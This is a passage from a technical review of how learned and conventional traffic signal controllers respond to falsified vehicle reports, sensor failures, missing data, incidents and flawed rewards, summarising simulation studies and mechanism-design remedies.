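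Yen and colleagues simulated dishonest drivers who claimed to have arrived 500 seconds earlier than they had. The waiting-time version of the signal took green time from other lanes and gave it to theirs, which the researchers call "priority plundering". With heavy traffic on one road and light traffic on the other, five such drivers in the quiet lanes raised the number of times the signal chose one of their phases by 147 over ten simulated hours, from 1,005 to 1,152. The increase was 111 when the five drivers were in the busy lanes. The queue-length version was unaffected because it doesn't use arrival times.

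That protection is narrow. A driver who can send reports posing as ten vehicles would mislead the queue-length version and might have less effect on the other version. Many learned controllers, including the one in Cologne, receive both queue lengths and waiting times, so a driver could exaggerate either.

*Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) applies a similar principle to rewards and penalties at automated intersections. The planner can observe the route a vehicle has taken so far, but relies on the vehicle to report the rest truthfully. It can therefore base incentives on the observed part alone, but this means treating vehicles with different destinations alike.

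### Rules under which honesty pays

In mechanism design, a branch of economics, researchers look for rules under which people do best by telling the truth. The best-known tool is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each participant pays for the harm their report causes others. *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management* (2023), a literature review, lists several studies that apply VCG or similar auctions to intersections, but notes that research on drivers' private information is still fairly limited.

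Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same time, and only one can go first. A ten-second wait costs driver A 3 cents and driver B 2 cents. If both report their costs honestly, A goes first and pays 2 cents, the cost of B's delay. If B claims that waiting costs 4 cents, B goes first but pays 3 cents, the cost of A's delay, to avoid a wait that would have cost 2 cents, and so loses a cent by lying.

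The Monaco figures suggest how strongly such a charge could deter cheating. On average, each colluder saved about 14 seconds and caused other drivers about 241 seconds of delay. If time is worth ten dollars an hour, the gain was worth 4 cents and the damage 67 cents, so few drivers would cheat if they had to pay for the damage.

Real traffic complicates the calculation because more vehicles keep arriving. Rey, Levin and Dixit (2020), in *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions*, designed payments that allow for this. The driver at the front of each lane declares a cost of waiting, and the intersection serves drivers in order from the highest declared cost to the lowest. A driver with true cost v* who declares v faces a total cost of

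C(v) = v* · W(v) + P(v),

where W is the expected wait and P the payment. A higher declaration shortens the wait but raises the payment. Rey and colleagues proved that C is lowest at v = v* if the payment equals the expected cost of the delay the driver causes, including delay to vehicles that have not yet arrived.

They compared this with an ordinary VCG auction in simulations of a million vehicles. The ordinary auction counts only the vehicles already present, so it charges too little for priority, and some drivers could lower their total cost by exaggerating. With the new payments, reporting honestly was the best choice on average almost everywhere.

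However, the simpler of their two methods assumes that vehicles arrive equally often in every lane. When arrival rates differed, it failed to reward honesty in three of the four lanes. The more detailed method worked in all four, but calculating one payment took a little under 0.1 seconds for four lanes, more than 10 seconds for six and more than 1,000 seconds for eight. The Cologne intersection has eight lanes, and its controller makes a decision every ten seconds.

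Rey and colleagues also checked six earlier designs and found that only two rewarded honesty, and only if no further vehicles arrived. In Vasirani and Ossowski's (2012) *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks*, vehicles bid for a slot of space and time in the intersection. Winners pay what they bid, so a driver can gain by bidding less than the slot is worth. In Lin and Jabari's (2020) *Pay for intersection priority*, vehicles trade time with each other, and those who go first pay those who wait. Simulations suggest the scheme resists dishonest drivers, but the paper gives no formal proof.

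Other designs reward honesty in more limited settings. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (2018) covers two vehicles. The system asks each vehicle for its earliest possible and preferred passing times, then chooses the best strategy for it, so neither gains by misleading the system. *GAMEOPT+* (2024) uses an auction at intersections without signals and argues that bidding one's true value is always the best strategy.

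### From single vehicles to phases, and to learned signals

Most of these mechanisms decide which vehicle goes next, while a traffic light serves a whole group at once. Roocroft and Rinaldi (2025), in *Metering traffic flows for perimeter control through auction-based signalling using connected vehicles*, come closer to an ordinary signal. Vehicles near the intersection bid for the phase they need, and their bids rise as they wait. The phase with the highest total wins. Each driver in it pays

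own bid × (runner-up's total / winner's total).

Under this formula, drivers can still save money by understating what their time is worth and relying on others' bids. Suppose the winning phase has bids totaling 10 cents, including 4 from one driver, and the runner-up has 8. That driver pays 4 × 8/10 = 3.2 cents. If the driver had bid 2.1 cents, the phase would still have won by 8.1 to 8, and the driver would have paid only 2.07. But if several drivers underbid, their phase may lose. Roocroft and Rinaldi did not test underbidding because they assume the system knows what each driver's time is worth.

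The auction does have one advantage against invented vehicles, because a false vehicle adds to a phase's total only if it bids, and it has to pay like any other if the phase wins. Appearing as ten vehicles would therefore be expensive, provided the system could collect the money.

Most work on truthful mechanisms concerns drivers who lie about how much their time is worth, which is a different lie from the one in Monaco. It assumes that each driver exists and is one vehicle. In *Security Vulnerabilities and Protection Algorithms for Backpressure-Based Traffic Signal Control*, Yen, Ghosal and colleagues (2021) study false data about the traffic itself, from drivers who misstate their arrival times and drivers who switch off their radios to hide from the signal. An auction-based algorithm reduced the effect of both, but they tested it only on backpressure signals.

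*Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (Al Mallah, Halabi and Farooq, 2020) combines game theory with a learned controller, tested on three simulated intersections in Montréal. The method gives less weight to data from roads where invented vehicles could do the most damage, and it reduced time loss at the attacked intersections by about 49%. But it assumes a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the signal loses. A driver who wants a shorter trip has different interests and would stop cheating if it were no longer worthwhile. The method limits the effect of false data but doesn't give drivers an incentive to report honestly.

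Payments can make honesty the best choice for drivers at a learned signal only if declaring a higher cost never gets a driver a later green. An auction that serves the highest bidder first has this property, but training a neural network to reduce delay does not guarantee it. Engineers would have to build the property into the policy or check it separately. They would also have to estimate how much delay each report causes, perhaps by comparing the policy's choices with and without it. That estimate would depend on the other vehicles' reports being true.

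## Can the signal be misled when nobody intends it?

A learned signal can choose badly without an attacker or a cheating driver. Its sensors may fail, it may count only the vehicles that broadcast their position (partial connectivity), traffic may differ from anything in its training, or its reward may leave out something that matters to road users. In simulation, missing data and road incidents have made some learned signals move traffic more slowly than a fixed-time plan. There is much less evidence about partial connectivity, and almost none about what happens when drivers and signals adapt to each other.

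### Broken sensors

Unlike a false radio message, which can only add vehicles, a broken sensor can hide real ones from the signal. In the invented scoring formula used earlier, north–south led east–west by 4.00 to 3.65. If the northern and southern sensors fail and report empty roads, the north–south score drops to zero. East–west then wins whenever anyone is waiting there, however long the north–south queue grows.

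Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, simulated such failures at one four-way intersection, using traffic volumes measured at a real intersection. A deep Q-network chose among four phases. For each phase, it received the length of the longest queue in the lanes that phase serves and the time since that phase was last green.

Both inputs limit the damage from a broken sensor. If a phase serves two lanes with six and four vehicles and the first lane's sensor wrongly reports zero, the input falls only from six to four. The time since the last green doesn't come from a traffic sensor, so the controller can learn to serve a phase that has been red for a long time even if its queue reads zero.

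In the first test, each working sensor had a 1% chance of failing at each time step, and each failed sensor had a 5% chance of recovering. A failure therefore lasted 20 steps on average, and about a sixth of the sensors were not working at any time. In the second test, failures were ten times rarer but lasted ten times as long. In the third, one sensor reported zero for two hours of a four-hour run. The researchers also tried dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so it does not depend on a few of them.

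| What reports zero | Travel time without dropout | Travel time with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Single lanes, short failures | 315 s | 222 s |
| All lanes of a phase, short failures | 355 s | 286 s |
| Single lanes, long failures | 259 s | 233 s |
| All lanes of a phase, long failures | 437 s | 281 s |
| One lane, for two hours | 223 s | 215 s |
| All lanes of one phase, for two hours | 241 s | 234 s |

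With every sensor working, travel time was 202 seconds under the learned signal, compared with 300 under an actuated signal and 341 under a fixed-time plan. Dropout helped in every test. Without it, long failures affecting whole phases made travel times under the learned signal much longer than under the fixed-time plan. When dropout was used, the learned signal always had shorter travel times than an actuated signal with perfectly working sensors, though by only 5% in the worst case.

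All the controllers in the table were trained on sensor failures. A controller trained without them was very unreliable when its sensors began to fail, so dropout supplements this training rather than replacing it.

Counting too many vehicles may be less serious than counting too few. Chen and colleagues report that Surtrac's designers accepted some overcounting because it gives the signal extra time to clear a queue. They also cite a finding that moderate overestimates improve adaptive control. But the Cologne attack shows that a large overcount on a single approach can do a lot of harm.

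### Intersections and vehicles with missing data

Some intersections have no sensors at all. The operator at least knows the data is missing there, whereas a zero from a broken sensor looks like an empty road. In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated networks where up to a quarter of the intersections had no sensors.

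They estimated each missing count by averaging the neighbouring intersections' counts from a moment earlier. If the lanes leading from four neighbours held 6, 10, 4 and 8 vehicles, the estimate would be 7. A second model estimated the missing rewards so that the program could also train on intersections without sensors. The table shows average travel times in seconds with 6.25% and 25% of intersections lacking sensors.

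| Control method | Hangzhou, 16 intersections | New York, 48 intersections | Synthetic grid, 16 intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time everywhere | 609 | 1,100 | 714 |
| Learned where sensors exist, fixed-time elsewhere | 337 / 396 | 286 / 1,013 | 641 / 574 |
| A separate learned policy for each intersection | 425 / 653 | 279 / 1,332 | 683 / 877 |
| One learned policy shared by all intersections | 330 / 331 | 193 / 317 | 326 / 540 |

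With a quarter of the sensors missing, separate policies did worse than fixed-time control in all three networks. A separate policy at an intersection without sensors learns entirely from estimates, so it trains on any errors in them. A shared policy also learns from intersections with real data, and beat fixed-time control in every case. Most methods did worse when two neighbouring intersections lacked sensors, probably because each estimate depends on the neighbours' counts.

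Data can also be missing for individual vehicles. In Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023), *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, the signals detected every vehicle and its lane, but for some vehicles the speed and exact position read zero. A moving car could therefore appear to be standing still. The researchers trained their controllers on small synthetic networks with complete data, then tested them on road networks from Manhattan and Luxembourg.

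In Luxembourg, with data missing for 60% of vehicles, two existing learned methods had travel times 10% and 16% longer than a fixed-time plan. RGLight, the researchers' own method, was still 8% faster than the plan. It combines two networks, one estimating the average return from each action and the other the whole range of possible returns. In Manhattan, all three learned methods beat the fixed-time plan even at 60%. How much missing data a learned signal can tolerate therefore depends on the road network as well as the method.

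Much of this problem remains open. In March 2026, Kwesiga and colleagues listed sensor failures and imperfect data as subjects for future research. Other researchers have started to reconstruct corrupted readings with diffusion models, which learn to recover clean data from noisy data.

### When only some vehicles are connected

A signal that counts only connected vehicles can miss a whole queue. If one in ten vehicles is connected, a queue of five has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of containing no connected vehicles, in which case the signal counts zero. The reported waiting time can also be too short, because the first connected vehicle may have arrived long after the queue began to form.

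Engineers could divide the count by the connected share. If a fraction p of vehicles is connected and n are waiting, this gives the right answer on average, but with a typical error of

√(n(1 − p)/p).

For a queue of ten vehicles, the error is about 3 vehicles when 50% are connected and 9.5 when 10% are. The correction would also magnify false reports, so one invented vehicle would count as ten when 10% of vehicles are connected.

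This correction cannot remove the bias that arises when the share of connected vehicles differs between roads. Suppose 40% of drivers on the northern road are connected and 10% on the eastern road. Five vehicles in the north would produce two reports on average, and ten in the east would produce one. The signal would tend to favour the north, although twice as many vehicles are waiting in the east. If connected cars are mostly newer, drivers from areas with older cars could regularly wait longer. This example rests on arithmetic, and researchers have yet to show how large the effect would be on real streets.

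The experimental evidence is more encouraging, but limited. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of detected vehicles in simulations of one to five intersections. Shi and colleagues report that learned control could improve travel in these simulations even when the share was low. Chen and colleagues cite a similar simulation result for adaptive signals in general. Neither result rules out longer waits for unconnected drivers, because average travel can improve while theirs gets worse. The Luxembourg result does not rule this out either, because those signals still had data on which lane every vehicle was in.

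### Traffic unlike the training data

A signal can also go wrong when every count is correct. If a crash blocks the road just beyond the stop line, the queue behind it looks like any other queue, but a green light does not clear it. The signal keeps giving the waiting vehicles green time they cannot use, much as happened with the invented vehicles in Cologne that never left.

Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) compared four learned methods with simpler ones on five simulated networks in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*. Two incidents blocked lanes at random places in each one-hour run. Drivers slowed near the blockage, changed lanes, and sometimes took another route after hearing about it or seeing the congestion. The table gives average travel times in seconds for four of the networks, without and with incidents. The learned method shown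 is a separate deep Q-network at each intersection. The "greedy" rule gives green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles.

| Network | Fixed-time | Greedy | Deep Q-networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic grid, 16 intersections | 205 / 214 | 145 / 161 | 146 / 192 |
| Cologne corridor, 3 intersections | 76 / 117 | 135 / 158 | 92 / 150 |
| Cologne region, 8 intersections | 115 / 129 | 85 / 93 | 86 / 102 |
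| Ingolstadt region, 21 intersections | 295 / 309 | 302 / 334 | 243 / 263 |

On the synthetic grid, the incidents added 32% to travel time under the deep Q-networks but only 11% under the greedy rule. In the Cologne corridor, the fixed-time plan was the fastest method tested, with or without incidents. The learned signals kept a clear lead in the Ingolstadt region. These figures may overstate how well the learned methods perform, because they come from each method's best stretch of training.

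Researchers disagree about whether training a signal on incidents helps it handle them. Rodrigues and Azevedo found that it helped a great deal. At their intersection, a blocked lane sometimes nearly tripled travel times when the signal had not been trained on incidents. After such training, travel times averaged 250 seconds, compared with 322 under actuated control. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that controllers trained on normal traffic often handled incidents better than those trained on incidents.

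The studies' different designs may explain their conflicting results. Rodrigues and Azevedo put the blockage on the same road, during the same two hours, in every run, so the controller could learn to handle that particular incident. Nguyen and colleagues varied the place, time and severity, and think their controllers adapted too closely to the incidents in training. Nobody can know where the next crash will be, so the second test is closer to real conditions.

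Letting the controller keep learning does not reliably solve the problem either. When Nguyen and colleagues moved deep Q-networks trained on normal traffic to the grid with incidents, travel time jumped from about 150 to nearly 400 seconds. It fell gradually as learning continued but remained erratic.

Changes in demand are easier to prepare for. Kwesiga and colleagues trained one controller on a single traffic pattern and another on three, then tested both on new patterns. On a pattern that differed from the single training pattern by 0.22, on a scale where 0 means identical, both controllers beat actuated control on most movements. On one that differed by 0.60, the controller trained on one pattern caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic, while the controller trained on three still beat actuated control on most movements.

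The second controller's test was less extreme, because one of its three training patterns differed from the test pattern by only 0.35. The result supports training on varied traffic, but doesn't show that a controller can handle every pattern. The broader training didn't clearly worsen performance on the original pattern, although it took about 1,250 simulated hours to stabilise instead of fewer than 500.

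Sudden growth in traffic can affect some learned methods much more than others. When Shi and colleagues doubled demand on a synthetic network, travel times were slightly longer with independent deep Q-networks than with a fixed-time plan, but 64% shorter with RGLight than with the plan.

### Rewards that leave someone waiting

A controller can optimize its reward correctly and still serve some road users badly. Suppose a new timing saves 600 drivers on the main road two seconds each but delays 60 left-turning drivers by an extra 15 seconds each. Total delay falls by 300 seconds, so a reward based on total delay improves.

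Kwesiga and colleagues observed a mild form of this. On the least familiar traffic pattern, the controller with broader training performed well overall, but two left turns with 60 vehicles an hour had slightly longer delays than under actuated control. They attribute the longer delays to the reward, which counts total delay at the intersection and so gives little weight to a movement with few vehicles.

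In *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control* (2023), Schumacher, Adriano and Giese tested how well different rewards served the goal of lowering carbon dioxide emissions. They trained deep Q-networks at a simulated crossing with two phases. Emissions tended to rise as the controller earned more of a reward that penalised braking, even though stopping and starting burns fuel. The rank correlation was 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. One possible reason is that a car held at a red light does not brake, but its engine keeps running.

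Rewarding low emissions directly did not work well either. The controller settled on a poor policy almost immediately and produced higher emissions than one rewarded for vehicle speed. The best result came from a reward that gave equal weight to short queues and little braking, although neither worked well alone. But adding queue length to the speed reward made emissions worse. The researchers could not predict from the separate rewards which combinations would succeed, so designers have to test each one.

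This experiment shows that a plausible reward can work against its designer's goal. Schumacher and colleagues measured emissions but not individual waits, so their results don't show whether anyone waited too long.

Pedestrians may be the most exposed to this problem. In a review cited by Chen and colleagues, only one of 160 papers on learned signals took pedestrians into account. If pedestrians appear in neither the observation nor the reward, the controller can't detect them and isn't trained to shorten their wait.

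### When drivers adapt to the signal

Researchers usually train a signal on traffic whose routes do not depend on what the signal does. On real streets, navigation apps send drivers to whichever road is faster. If a signal gives one road more green, more drivers may choose that road, its queue may grow, and the signal may give it even more green. This could be harmless if the road has room to spare, but it could also draw through traffic onto a small street and leave drivers on the crossing road waiting. If the controller kept learning, each change in its policy could change the traffic it was learning from.

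There is hardly any direct evidence that signals can be misled when nobody intends it. The incident simulations by Nguyen and colleagues come closest, since drivers changed routes while signals were learning. But the drivers were reacting to blocked roads and congestion, and the researchers did not measure how much of the extra delay came from rerouting.

Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, studied vehicles that adapt to one another. They simulated 1,200 drivers in a small Hungarian town and replaced about a third of them with automated cars that learned which routes to take. When the automated cars were set to minimise their own travel time, it fell by 4.6%, while human drivers' travel time rose by 0.7%. When they were set to delay human drivers, human drivers' travel time rose by 5.4% and the automated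 cars' rose by 36%.

The junctions in this simulation followed priority rules and had no learned signals, so the experiment shows that learning vehicles can shift traffic between roads, but not how a learning signal would respond. To test that, researchers would have to let vehicles and signals adapt in the same simulation, then repeat it with the routes held fixed.

### Could an operator tell a fault from an attack?

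An operator could sometimes tell a fault from an attack, but rarely from the counts alone. A count that drops to zero suggests a dead sensor, since false messages can only add vehicles. An unexpectedly high count is harder to interpret because it could come from a detector stuck in the "occupied" state, a car with a faulty satellite receiver, or someone reporting vehicles that don't exist.

In the Cologne attack, the false queue did not shrink during a green light, which a simple check might have caught. But a real queue behind a crash doesn't shrink either, so the same check could lead the operator to discard a correct count. A camera or a second detector could show whether the vehicles exist, but it would not reveal whether a false count was deliberate.

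Faults are probably much more common than attacks, so even a suspicious pattern can be more likely to come from a fault. For example, if there were 100 faults for every attack (an invented figure, like the next one), and a pattern were 20 times as likely in an attack as in a fault, the odds would still be 100 to 20 against an attack, a probability of about 17%.

The operator's first step is to stop relying on the suspect data, whether a fault or an attack caused it. The next step depends on the cause. A technician can repair a broken detector, but an attacker may send new false counts until the authorities revoke the credentials. To find the cause, the operator would have to inspect the equipment and check which credentials were used to sign the reports, so the system would need to keep a record of them.

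## Are learned signals easier to mislead than older kinds?

Researchers have not shown that learned signals are easier to mislead than other signals that use live data. In tests of I-SIG, a US signal program that does not learn, one false vehicle raised delay by 68%. A fixed-time plan is immune to false live data because it uses none. In comparisons with max-pressure control, random errors usually did more harm to learned signals, while dead sensors did more harm to max-pressure control. A learned signal can also perform much worse under attack and still produce shorter waits than the plan it replaced.

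### How one false vehicle misleads I-SIG

The rule-based program I-SIG sets its green lights using the positions and speeds that connected vehicles report. The US Department of Transportation sponsored it, and in tests at real intersections in Arizona and California it cut total delay by 26.6%. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen, Yin and colleagues examined how a single dishonest vehicle could affect it. The vehicle has valid credentials and may be parked nearby. The attacker knows how I-SIG works and receives the same messages as the signal, but can falsify only the vehicle's own position and speed.

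I-SIG estimates when each vehicle will reach the stop line by dividing its distance from the line by its speed. It then searches for the signal plan with the least total delay. In each plan, one stage serves the straight-ahead and left-turn traffic on one road, and the next stage does the same for the crossing road.

I-SIG can in theory plan as many stages as it needs to serve everyone, but the roadside computer has to finish within the minimum green time, usually five to seven seconds. Planning three stages took more than three seconds, so the developers set the limit at two, which gives each movement only one green in the plan. The program first looks for plans that leave the fewest vehicles unserved, then compares their delay.

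This order of priorities lets one late arrival distort the whole plan, a weakness that Chen, Yin and colleagues call the "last vehicle advantage". In an invented example, the last real vehicle on the main road will arrive in 15 seconds, and a false report adds one due in 45 seconds. If the maximum green allows it, I-SIG holds the green for the false vehicle. Ten drivers on the crossing road then each wait 30 seconds longer, which adds 300 vehicle-seconds of delay. With more stages, the program could leave the late vehicle for the next green.

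Researchers took 873 moments from simulated traffic at a typical four-way intersection and tried every possible combination of false arrival time and movement at each moment. The most harmful combination at each moment raised the estimated total delay by 68.1% on average. I-SIG had reduced delay by 26.6% in the earlier tests, so delay under attack would be (1 − 0.266) × 1.681 = 1.234 times the delay without I-SIG, or 23.4% more. The comparison is rough because the two percentages come from different experiments.

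With five stages, the increase was only 11.5%. Most of the remaining harm came from giving a green light to an empty lane or extending a green by up to four seconds. Without false data, two-stage plans caused only 6.5% more delay than five-stage plans, so the shortcut had seemed to do little harm.

### When I-SIG has to guess how many vehicles are waiting

If fewer than 95% of vehicles are connected, I-SIG estimates where the unconnected ones are. It finds the stopped connected vehicle farthest from the stop line, treats that position as the end of the queue, and assumes one vehicle for every 6.56 metres. It also adds vehicles where a connected one seems to be slowing behind something. If the total is still lower than the share of connected vehicles implies, it adds more farther back.

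A single false report can therefore make I-SIG estimate that about 30 vehicles are waiting in an empty lane, if the report places a stopped vehicle 200 metres from the stop line.

Chen, Yin and colleagues also simulated a real intersection, using an hour of traffic they had filmed and counted. The attacker sent a false report each time I-SIG made a plan. The table shows the increase in total delay.

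| Share of vehicles connected | Two-stage planning | Five-stage planning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Planning further ahead nearly eliminated the harm when every vehicle was connected, but made it much worse when some were not. A five-stage plan can postpone serving real vehicles, and the attacker can then cause another postponement at the next plan. Left-turn queues grew until they spilled into the through lanes and blocked them. I-SIG then counted more than 80 vehicles in the through lanes, some of them fake, so it gave the left turn only the minimum green time, which kept the through lanes blocked. On one approach, about 22% of the vehicles that arrived during the jam needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

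One false vehicle was enough to mislead I-SIG, so a signal that uses no learning can still be very easy to mislead. The main Cologne attacks used up to 10 or 20 false vehicles per lane, but this difference does not show that I-SIG is weaker overall, because its attacker knew the algorithm and received data from every approach.

### Other signals that do not learn

Keeping I-SIG's algorithm secret would not have prevented the attack. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) simulated an attacker who trains a surrogate model of the algorithm on the messages that vehicles and the signal broadcast. The surrogate consists of decision trees, which predict the length of each green light through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than nine vehicles are queuing.

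The surrogate was trained and tested on 30 simulated hours, in which I-SIG made about 2,200 plans. The number of approaching vehicles and the arrival time of the last one were enough to predict the length of a stage to within about 1.3 seconds on average. When the surrogate replaced I-SIG at the intersection and received no false data, total delay rose by only 1.5%.

The attacker used the surrogate to find the false data that would change the green times most. One false vehicle per plan, with a falsified arrival time, raised total delay by 19%. Up to ten false vehicles raised it by 23% in a test where the attacker changed only the vehicle counts. At this signal, the timing of false vehicles seems to matter more than their number.

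The gap between this 19% and the 68% in the earlier study does not show how much an attacker gains by knowing the algorithm. Huang and colleagues simulated a different intersection and measured delay over five hours of traffic, while the 68% is an estimate from separate moments. The attacker in their simulation also looked for the largest change in the signal plan, which is not always the most harmful change.

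The University of Michigan team that identified the four points of entry compared an actuated signal with a planner similar to I-SIG but with no limit on the number of stages. At a simulated intersection, with attackers held to the same limit on how far they could change each count, the worst attack raised delay about sixfold under actuated control and by about a third under the planner. The actuated signal relied on detectors at the stop line, while the planner used data on traffic along the whole approach. Even under its worst attack, the planner caused only 7% more delay than the actuated signal with unaltered data. One attack on the actuated signal reduced delay by 5%, because hiding some left-turning vehicles gave busier movements more green time.

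The choice of input also mattered in the backpressure simulations by Yen and colleagues. False arrival times misled the rule based on the first vehicle's wait, but only slightly affected two others, one that adds up the waits of all vehicles in a lane and one that combines the queue length with the first vehicle's wait. When the data are accurate, the first-vehicle rule has the advantage that it does not leave a driver stuck in a quiet lane just because few others are waiting there. The researchers did not test false vehicle counts.

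Fixed-time control can also be misled, because engineers calculate the timing plan from past traffic counts. *Vulnerability of Fixed-Time Control of Signalized Intersections to Cyber-Tampering* (2016) examines an attacker who falsifies the sensor data behind these counts, and warns that this could cause inefficient timing or, in extreme cases, disastrous congestion. Such an attack would work slowly, and engineers could check the counts before using them, but a bad plan would stay in place until someone revised it.

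### Learned signals against a fixed-time plan

In Stern and Kiani's Minnesota simulation, the learned signals performed worse as the number of fake vehicles grew, while the fixed-time plan performed the same.

To simulate an attack, the program drew a random number from a bell curve with a mean between 1 and 5, removed any minus sign, and added the result to the vehicle counts for one randomly chosen phase. The lightest attack therefore added about 1.2 vehicles on average, and the heaviest about 5. The researchers tested each attack level in ten 45-minute simulations and counted the stopped vehicles.

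The results appear only as curves, so readers must estimate by eye how strong an attack must be before the learned signals lose their advantage. A deliberate attack of the same size could do more harm than random false vehicles, which sometimes go to a phase that should have had the green anyway. The learned signals may also have been less reliable than they could have been, because they trained on only 2,000 decisions, compared with 100,000 for the Cologne controller.

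The comparison with a fixed-time plan cannot separate the effect of learning from the effect of using live data, because a fixed-time plan does not respond to counts, whether true or false. An actuated or max-pressure signal given the same false counts would have been a better test, since it uses live data without learning.

### Learned signals against max-pressure control

Li and colleagues provide a more useful comparison because, while testing a method for repairing corrupted data, they also measured how several controllers performed without it. The table shows average travel times in seconds for one of their datasets, a simulated network of 12 intersections in Jinan, China. CoLight and MPLight are learned controllers. Where a cell has two figures, they are the lowest and highest results across two strengths of noise or attack. The policy-aware attacks are MAD and MinQ, described earlier.

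| Problem with the data | Fixed-time | Max-pressure | CoLight | MPLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (bell-curve) noise | 428 | 286–290 | 317–329 | 328–339 |
| Uniform random noise | 428 | 313–321 | 483–497 | 418–435 |
| Policy-aware attacks | 428 | No result | 455–521 | 339–356 |
| A quarter of sensor data missing | 428 | 352 | 343 | 552 |
| Half of sensor data missing | 428 | 1,060 | 699 | 1,046 |

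Max-pressure control worked best under random noise. It beat the fixed-time plan in every noise test on five datasets from Jinan and Hangzhou, while CoLight did worse than the plan in every test with uniform noise. This is possibly because max-pressure control adds up queues with known weights, so random errors partly cancel out. A neural network may respond unpredictably to combinations of numbers that never occurred in its training.

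Results for max-pressure control under policy-aware attacks are missing because MAD and MinQ use a policy's probabilities or value estimates, which max-pressure control does not have. An attacker could still mislead it with a simpler calculation, since its formula is public and a longer upstream queue always increases a phase's total.

The results for the policy-aware attacks, MAD and MinQ, also understate the worst case for the learned signals. MPLight did worse under uniform random noise than under these attacks, which were designed to mislead it. An ideal attacker with the same limits could do at least as much harm as random noise, so MAD and MinQ evidently missed choices that would have done more harm.

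The ranking reversed when the western and eastern sensors failed. Max-pressure control was slower than both learned controllers on all five datasets, and all three were slower than the fixed-time plan. Max-pressure control generally won't give a green to a road that appears empty while vehicles are waiting elsewhere, but a learned policy may still do so occasionally.

The Jinan and Hangzhou results do not include tests with accurate data, so they cannot show how much performance each controller lost. A smaller test by Li and colleagues, on a simulated Cologne network, does include that baseline. MPLight's average travel time for ordinary vehicles rose from 54.4 to 67.5 seconds (24%) with either Gaussian or uniform noise. Under max-pressure control, it rose from 56.5 to 66.7 seconds (18%) with Gaussian noise and to 73.0 seconds (29%) with uniform noise. Neither controller was clearly more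 fragile in this test, which is the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison. However, it covers only random noise, and an attacker would choose errors that do more harm.

Learned controllers can also differ greatly from one another. On one of the Hangzhou datasets, the average travel time was 496 seconds with the fixed-time plan. Under the various kinds of noise and attack, it was 309 to 360 seconds with MPLight and 507 to 982 seconds with CoLight. A city that chose between learned and non-learned control without testing the particular controller could easily make the wrong choice.

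### Worse than before, or worse than the alternative?

A learned signal under attack can perform much worse than normal and still do better than a fixed-time plan. When Saleh and colleagues added up to twenty fake vehicles per lane in Cologne, the learned signal's average wait rose from 5.3 to 27.2 seconds but stayed below the fixed-time plan's 38.9 seconds.

However, that plan was probably poor. If the learned signal's advantage were only as large as in Alsaqabi's simulation, a good plan in Cologne would have an average wait of about ten seconds. The learned signal would then have a longer average wait than the good plan whenever it was attacked. Even with only ten invented vehicles per lane, its average wait was 15.4 seconds.

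A city would also have to consider how often attacks happen. If the signal is under attack for a share p of the time, its average wait is

5.3 + (27.2 − 5.3) × p.

This stays below ten seconds as long as p is less than about 21%, so on average a learned signal could be the better choice even if it were under attack for several hours each day. But the average doesn't reflect when attacks happen, and an attacker could choose rush hour or the moment an ambulance needs to get through.

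A fixed-time plan is also a useful fallback, because an operator who notices the attack can end its harm by switching to the plan. In Cologne, switching would have lengthened waits with the poor plan but shortened them with a good one. An operator therefore needs to know how well the fallback performs, as well as whether the data is false.

### Does the weakness come from live data or from learning?

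False data can mislead any signal that responds to live data. I-SIG, actuated control and the learned signals all reduce delay by adjusting to the traffic that vehicles or sensors report, so they can all lose some of that benefit when the reports are wrong. Replacing a learned policy with a hand-written rule would not remove this weakness.

Learning makes the possible harm harder to predict. Stern and Kiani point out that traditional actuated controllers have mathematical limits on how much bad data can worsen their performance, while learned ones have no such guarantee. Max-pressure control shows how a simple formula can limit the harm. If an attacker permanently adds 20 false vehicles to the north–south phase, the east–west phase still gets a green once its real queue is more than 20 vehicles longer than the real north–south queue, ignoring downstream queues and differences in how fast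 lanes empty. If the intersection has enough capacity, the false vehicles cannot make the east–west queue grow forever.

A guaranteed limit can still allow a lot of harm. In this example, the east–west queue would settle at around 20 vehicles. If 400 vehicles an hour arrive on that road, each would wait about 20/400 of an hour, or three minutes. That is far longer than the average wait at the learned Cologne signal under attack, although the settings differ and the Cologne average includes drivers who benefited from the attack. Nobody appears to have tested max-pressure control with the false reports used in Cologne.

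The data a signal receives may matter as much as whether its rules are learned or hand-written. A controller that receives waiting times as well as queue lengths can give a green to drivers who have waited very long, even if the reported queue on another road is longer. Waiting times could help either kind of signal recover from false counts, but they also give an attacker another number to falsify.

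## Can false data be caught before the signal acts on it?

In simulation, checks on incoming data catch most crude false reports, but nobody has shown that they protect a learned signal from an attacker who knows how the checks work. The detectors with the fullest published results protect I-SIG, the rule-based program from the previous section. One caught at least 95% of attacks but also raised false alarms on 7% of ordinary signal plans. A signal makes thousands of decisions a day and attacks are probably rare, so at that rate nearly every alarm would be false.

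### Physical limits

The simplest checks reject data that cannot be true. Saleh and colleagues suggest limiting how fast a reported queue may grow and checking whether reports from different approaches are consistent, but they tested neither idea.

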